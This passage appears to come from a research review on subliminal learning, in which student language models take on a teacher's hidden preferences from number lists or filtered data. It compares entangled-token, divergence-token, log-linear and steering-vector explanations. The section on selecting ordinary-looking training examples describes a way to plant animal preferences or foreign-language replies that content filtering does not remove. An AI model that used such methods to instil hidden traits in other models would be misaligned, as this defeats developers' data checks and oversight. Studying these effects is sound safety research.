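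The watermark's trace in the model's ordinary output was too weak to detect well, so Sander and colleagues fed the model watermarked text and checked whether each next token it predicted was on the green list. This recreates the contexts in which the model would have learned the pattern. They scored up to millions of tokens, counting each combination of tokens only once so that repetition could not distort the result.

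These students learned the pattern in their training text but did not acquire a preference on another subject, so their results show only part of what happens in subliminal learning. A watermark's pattern also comes from a rule about tokens and a key, and that rule does not depend on the teacher's weights. The owl teacher's numbers follow no such rule, so researchers have had to look inside the model for a link between numbers and owls.

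### Entangled tokens

Zur, Loftus and colleagues (2025), in *It's Owl in the Numbers*, traced this link to the model's output head. The output head gives each token a direction, and a token's logit depends on how far the model's last internal representation points in that direction. The vocabulary has many more tokens than the representation has dimensions, so the directions overlap, as in superposition. Anything that raises the logit for "owl" therefore slightly raises the logits of some other tokens. Zur and colleagues call such tokens entangled.

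For example, suppose every direction has length 1, and the directions for "owl" and "087" have an inner product of 0.1. If the owl prompt moves the teacher's representation by 2 in the "owl" direction, the logit for "087" rises by 0.2. This increases the probability of "087" by about 22% relative to that of a number whose logit doesn't change.

To raise the logit for "087" by 0.2, a student may learn to move its representation by 0.2 in that token's direction. This raises the logit for "owl" by only 0.02, so a single entangled number would have little effect. But fifty such numbers, with directions at right angles to one another, would raise it by 1, making "owl" 2.7 times as likely as before relative to an animal whose logit did not change.

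Zur and colleagues tested the link without training. They told Qwen2.5-7B in its system prompt that it loved the number 23, and its probability of naming the cat as its favourite animal rose from 1% to 90%. This kind of prompting worked for 12 of 18 animals, compared with 7 for subliminal learning in the original study. Both methods worked for bears, cats and penguins, and neither worked for bulls, dogs or lions. For most animals, the entangled numbers also appeared more often in that animal's training data than in other animals' data.

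They suggested that about 30,000 sampled examples leak enough of the teacher's logits for a student to learn from these unlikely tokens, much as students recovered memorised labels from soft labels. To test this, they restricted a GPT-4.1 nano teacher to tokens with a probability above 0.05, and the success rate for owls fell from 60% to about 28%. Unlikely tokens therefore seem to carry part of the signal, but they can't carry all of it.

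Other results count against entanglement as the main cause. Blank and colleagues recount that Schrodi and colleagues still found subliminal learning after removing entangled tokens from the training data. Nief and colleagues found that a preference for cats passed to the student most strongly when the teacher always wrote its most likely token, so the student never saw the unlikely ones. (A preference for eagles passed more strongly when the teacher sampled at a higher temperature.)

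A general rise in the logit for "cat" would also make a student more likely to name cats as the animal it hates. Amjith and colleagues found that students of a cat-loving teacher never did this.

### Positions where teachers disagree

Schrodi and colleagues attributed the signal to "divergence tokens", the tokens at positions in the training text where teachers with different preferences would predict different next tokens. Given the same numbers so far, an owl-loving teacher and a cat-loving teacher usually agree on the most likely next digit. Only the rare positions where they disagree contain information about which teacher the student is learning from.

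The main evidence comes from masking these positions, which means leaving them out of the loss. Nief and colleagues report that this eliminated the effect, while Amjith and colleagues report that it removed most of the transfer. A small part of the data therefore seems to contain most of the signal.

This may explain why varied data help. Feng (2026), in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, points out that only the teacher's actual trait fits all the divergence tokens at once. Suppose each token fits the true trait and half of the other possible traits. One token would then rule out only half of the others, but after ten different tokens only about one in a thousand would still fit. Seeing the same ten again would rule out no more.

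A divergence token can depend on everything before it in the list, so on this account the order of the numbers should matter. When Cloud and colleagues shuffled a GPT-4.1 nano teacher's numbers across all its replies, transfer fell sharply. Schrodi and colleagues found the same in Qwen and Gemma models.

Tang and colleagues got a different result with Pythia-160M, a small open model with 160 million weights. They counted how often each number came first in the teacher's replies. They then took lists written by the model without the preference and replaced every number with a random draw from those frequencies. The new lists contained no information about order or context, yet they retained 40% to 92% of the transfer across four traits and three versions of the model. In four models from the OLMo family, they retained only 5% to 36%.

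Simple number frequencies can therefore be enough to transfer a trait in some models, while others need information about context. For Pythia, this depended mainly on the teacher. When Tang and colleagues used versions of Pythia saved at different points in its original training, the share of transfer that survived varied with the teacher's version but little with the student's.

### Many weak correlations

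Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, explain the effect without singling out particular tokens. They start from the hypothesis that a language model's probabilities have a simple linear structure. For a system prompt $s$, a request $p$ and a reply $r$,

$$\log \Pr(r \mid s, p) \approx \phi(s) \cdot \psi(p, r)$$

where $\phi$ turns the system prompt into a list of perhaps 10,000 numbers, and $\psi$ does the same for the request and reply together. If $\varnothing$ stands for an empty system prompt, the owl prompt changes the log-probability of any reply by about

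$$v \cdot \psi(p, r), \quad \text{where } v = \phi(s) - \phi(\varnothing)$$

The vector $v$ is thus a direction for loving owls, and every possible training example, whatever its subject, points slightly towards or away from it.

Shetty, Syla and Li (2026), in lecture notes with the same title, derive subliminal learning from this. The owl teacher's replies are usually more likely with the owl prompt than without it, so they tend to point towards $v$. The average change in log-probability over the teacher's replies is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions and is never negative. In the example where half of the numbers became 20% more likely, the divergence is about 0.02 per number, or 0.2 for a reply of ten numbers.

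Fine-tuning then moves the model in roughly the direction of the sum of its training examples. Suppose each example is a vector of length 1 with a component of 0.01 along $v$, and the rest points in a random direction. Over 10,000 examples, the components along $v$ add up to 100, while the random parts mostly cancel, leaving a total length of about $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$. The sum therefore has a cosine of 0.71 with $v$, compared with 0.01 for a single example.

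Two random directions in a space of 10,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.01. About half of the examples in any large dataset should therefore point slightly towards owls by chance. If so, researchers could produce subliminal effects by selecting existing text, without a teacher writing any.

Aden-Ali and colleagues tested this on preference data, in which each request has a preferred reply and a rejected one. They selected the examples for which a chosen system prompt most strengthened a model's preference for the preferred reply, and removed any directly related to the target behaviour. Some student models trained on the selected examples without the system prompt acquired preferences for particular animals or objects. Others replied in a foreign language, although all their training examples were in English.

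This is good evidence that a trait can emerge from many examples that are each almost irrelevant to it, but weaker evidence that number lists work in exactly the same way. The derivation assumes that fine-tuning mostly changes $\phi(\varnothing)$, the model's default state, and leaves $\psi$ almost unchanged. Shetty and colleagues call this assumption a working hypothesis. Also, Feng found that larger trainable adapters made transfer stronger with selected preference data but weaker with number lists.

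### A steering vector that the student relearns

The direction $v$ in the log-linear account is abstract, but Blank and colleagues looked for a similar direction in the model's internal activations. As a language model processes text, each layer adds to a running list of numbers called the residual stream. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to this stream to change the model's behaviour. To find the teacher's vector, Blank and colleagues averaged the difference that the trait prompt makes to the residual stream $h$ over many requests $x$:

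$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,h(\text{trait prompt}, x) - h(\text{neutral prompt}, x)\,\big]$$

They then tested whether this vector could replace the prompt. When they removed the prompt and added the vector while the teacher wrote its numbers, students still acquired the trait. When they kept the prompt but removed the vector, the effect almost disappeared.

The student learns a vector similar to the teacher's. Blank and colleagues compared the student's residual stream before and after fine-tuning, and found that the change became more closely aligned with the teacher's vector during training. For students trained on ordinary numbers, the cosine similarity stayed at about 0.1. Adding the student's learned vector to the untrained model reproduced much of the preference. Undoing the change along that vector in the trained student removed more than half, but not all, of the trait-related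 behaviour.

The calculation behind Cloud and colleagues' theorem suggests why training on numbers would teach this vector. If the student could learn only a constant vector added to its activations, the same formula would apply, with the teacher's steering vector replacing its change in weights. The student would then move towards the teacher's vector if that vector had any effect on numbers, whatever it means in other contexts. Blank and colleagues found a small, consistent component along the teacher's vector when they computed gradients on real training data. Students also learned random vectors that matched no recognisable trait.

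This account may explain how meaningless data can transmit a trait. A vector for loving cats makes a model talk about cats, but it also incidentally affects which numbers the model writes. Filtering out any mention of cats leaves these incidental effects in place, and a copy of the model can relearn the vector from them. In a different model, the same numbers need not correspond to the same vector. Consistent with this, steering OLMo with its own trait vectors made it worse at predicting the numbers written by a Qwen teacher with the same traits.

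It also helps predict which traits will pass to a student. Among 16 animals tested in Qwen, students generally acquired preferences for the ones whose vectors most changed the untrained model's favourite animal, with a rank correlation of 0.75. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect, and students did not acquire those preferences. Tang and colleagues also found a strong correlation in Pythia, but it disappeared when they controlled for how strongly each teacher expressed its preference.

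Zhao and Zhong compared several accounts by testing how well each predicted transfer among 30 colours, 30 cities, 30 animals and 30 trees. Within each group, they measured how much every teacher trait changed the student's probability of giving every possible answer. They then correlated these 900 values with measures based on the different accounts. For Qwen students trained on sampled two-digit numbers, the correlations were:

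| Measure | Colours | Cities | Animals | Trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the teacher's steering vector | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Similarity of the shifts in number probabilities | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Shifts weighted by each number's entanglement | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Information in the ten most entangled numbers | −0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 | −0.13 |

Steering predicted transfer best. Changes in number probabilities also predicted it fairly well, as expected if the teacher's vector causes them. Most of the entanglement measures were nearly useless as predictors.

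Further support comes from a model that processes both images and text. Amjith and colleagues found that students trained only on numbers also represented unrelated photographs as slightly more like pictures of the teacher's favourite thing. Adding one constant vector to the untrained model reproduced this shift. The resulting shift was 211% as large as the student's, partly because the researchers had measured the vector on text, where the student had changed more.

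The student does not always apply its vector everywhere. The standard system prompt for Qwen models contains the model's name, and Nief and colleagues found that switching off the trained adapter at the word "Qwen" alone removed most of the preference. They also fine-tuned a student of a wolf-loving teacher with a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. With that prompt, the student named the wolf as its favourite animal in 97.9% of answers, but with the standard Qwen prompt it did so in only 0.9%. The student had apparently learned to add the vector when the prompt contained the name used in training.

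*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that students imitate a steering vector if their teacher was steered, but not if it was prompted. Blank and colleagues, however, found such a vector in students of prompted teachers. Differences in models or measurements might explain the disagreement, but for now the steering account is unsettled. Both studies locate the signal in structure without obvious meaning. Adding random noise to the weights of both teacher and student made transfer 2.7 times stronger in Gemma and 1.8 times stronger in Llama.

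### Removing the animals from the teacher's probabilities

A student that trains on full probabilities could pick up the trait by a simpler route. A language model's soft labels include a probability for "bear" at every position, even in a text about something else, just as the soft labels in the missing-3 experiment included one for "3". In October 2026, Tang and colleagues tested how much of the transfer depends on this kind of dark knowledge.

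Researchers gave a Pythia-160M teacher a preference for bears by fine-tuning it on documents that describe bears as people's favourite animal. A student model then continued passages of ordinary text, and the teacher supplied its probabilities for every next token. The researchers removed passages that mentioned bears or used related words. In the main test, the loss used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position.

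The teacher's preference showed up even in these short lists. Words related to bears were among its ten most likely tokens more than a hundred times as often as in the original model, although most of the changes involved words unrelated to animals. Tang and colleagues then removed from both models' logits 43 tokens that spell the names of ten animals, so the loss no longer depended directly on the probability either model assigned to those names.

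Transfer fell sharply but stayed above that of a control student whose teacher had no preference for bears. Preferences for other animals, trees and colours gave similar results. Most of the transfer in this setting therefore seems to be classical dark knowledge, since the teacher's probabilities directly reflect its preference. The rest must have come through other tokens, but some of these may still have been related to bears, so this transfer may also have depended on meaning.

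This result shows that experiments with full probabilities can make subliminal learning look more mysterious than it is. It does not explain the number lists, where the student is trained only on sampled numbers, without probabilities for animal names. Experiments with full probabilities also need much less data. A few hundred different passages, each used many times, produced about 90% as much transfer as 20,000 passages, because a soft label gives the whole distribution without sampling noise.

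### How the ability develops during training

Tang and colleagues also used versions of Pythia-160M saved during its original training, which lasted 143,000 steps. When the teacher and student both started from the same early version, number lists transferred the teacher's preference only weakly. Transfer rose sharply for versions saved late in training. The early teachers had learned their preferences almost perfectly, so weak preferences in the teachers could not explain the difference.

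When the researchers paired teachers and students from different stages of training, they found that transmitting a trait and acquiring one are separate abilities. For instance, the version from step 85,000 was a better teacher than student. The product of one number for the teacher's version and another for the student's, corrected for how close together the versions were, explained about 95% to 98% of the variation in transfer.

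The theorem about shared starting weights applies equally at every stage of training, so it cannot explain this growth by itself. How far the student moves depends on how the model represents numbers and animals, and it learns those representations over time. Shetty and colleagues likewise note that the linear structure the log-linear account relies on is absent in an untrained model and emerges during pretraining.

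### Is the effect an artefact of LoRA?

Most experiments on open models fine-tune the student with LoRA, which freezes each weight matrix $W_0$ and trains a small correction to it:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are narrow matrices, $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction, and the rank $r$ limits the number of independent directions in which the correction can act. For a 4,000 × 4,000 matrix, full fine-tuning changes 16 million weights, while LoRA at rank 8 trains only 64,000.

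Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is an artefact of low-rank fine-tuning. In their experiments, transfer was strongest at a medium rank, which was 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, owls and wolves. It was weak at very low and high ranks, and disappeared with full fine-tuning. They suggest that a student with few trainable directions learns to reproduce the numbers by learning the preference entangled with them, while one with more freedom may find another way to reproduce them. Blank and colleagues also found no effect with full fine-tuning in three models.

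Feng challenged this by tuning the learning rate for each rank. Nief and colleagues had used the same rate throughout, but lower ranks need higher rates. With tuned rates, low-rank students acquired the trait from 10,000 examples, while high-rank and fully fine-tuned students needed more data. At 250,000 examples, students at every rank acquired it, and full fine-tuning approached the same level as the dataset grew towards a million. Feng excluded students that no longer wrote coherent text, so the result does not come from broken models.

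Longer training alone was not enough. At high ranks, 40 passes through 10,000 examples produced less transfer than two passes through 25,800, even though the 40 passes included almost eight times as many examples, counting repeats. This fits the idea that students need many different divergence tokens, but it does not explain why high ranks need so many more of them.

Some negative results may also come from the way researchers measure preferences. In one of Feng's runs with full fine-tuning, the student's probability of answering "cat" rose smoothly from the start, but its written answers did not change for about a thousand steps. The usual way of generating answers excludes unlikely tokens, so a growing preference can stay hidden until its token is likely enough to be included.

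The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, can also affect whether a trait transfers. Blank and colleagues found that plain gradient descent did not transmit preferences in language models, because a few weights with very large gradients dominated each step. Optimizers such as Adam avoid this by scaling the step for each weight separately. But Tang and colleagues obtained transfer in Pythia-160M using plain gradient descent with full fine-tuning and a much higher learning rate, so transfer requires neither LoRA nor Adam.

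"Artefact" is therefore too strong a word, especially as the small digit network learned without LoRA. But Nief and colleagues are right that the effect is fragile. Developers who fine-tune all of a model's weights on 10,000 examples may see no effect, while the same data can considerably change a student trained with LoRA.

### Exceptions to the shared base model

On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic cited the fact that traits failed to pass between different base models as evidence that the signal is unrelated to the trait's meaning. Later work by Tang and colleagues, Aden-Ali and colleagues, and Hu and colleagues found that traits sometimes do pass between different models, so a shared base model usually helps but is not necessary. The log-linear account allows for this because it rests on the assumption that different models represent requests and replies in similar ways. The steering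 account explains why such transfer is not typical, since a vector's incidental effects on numbers are likely to differ between models.
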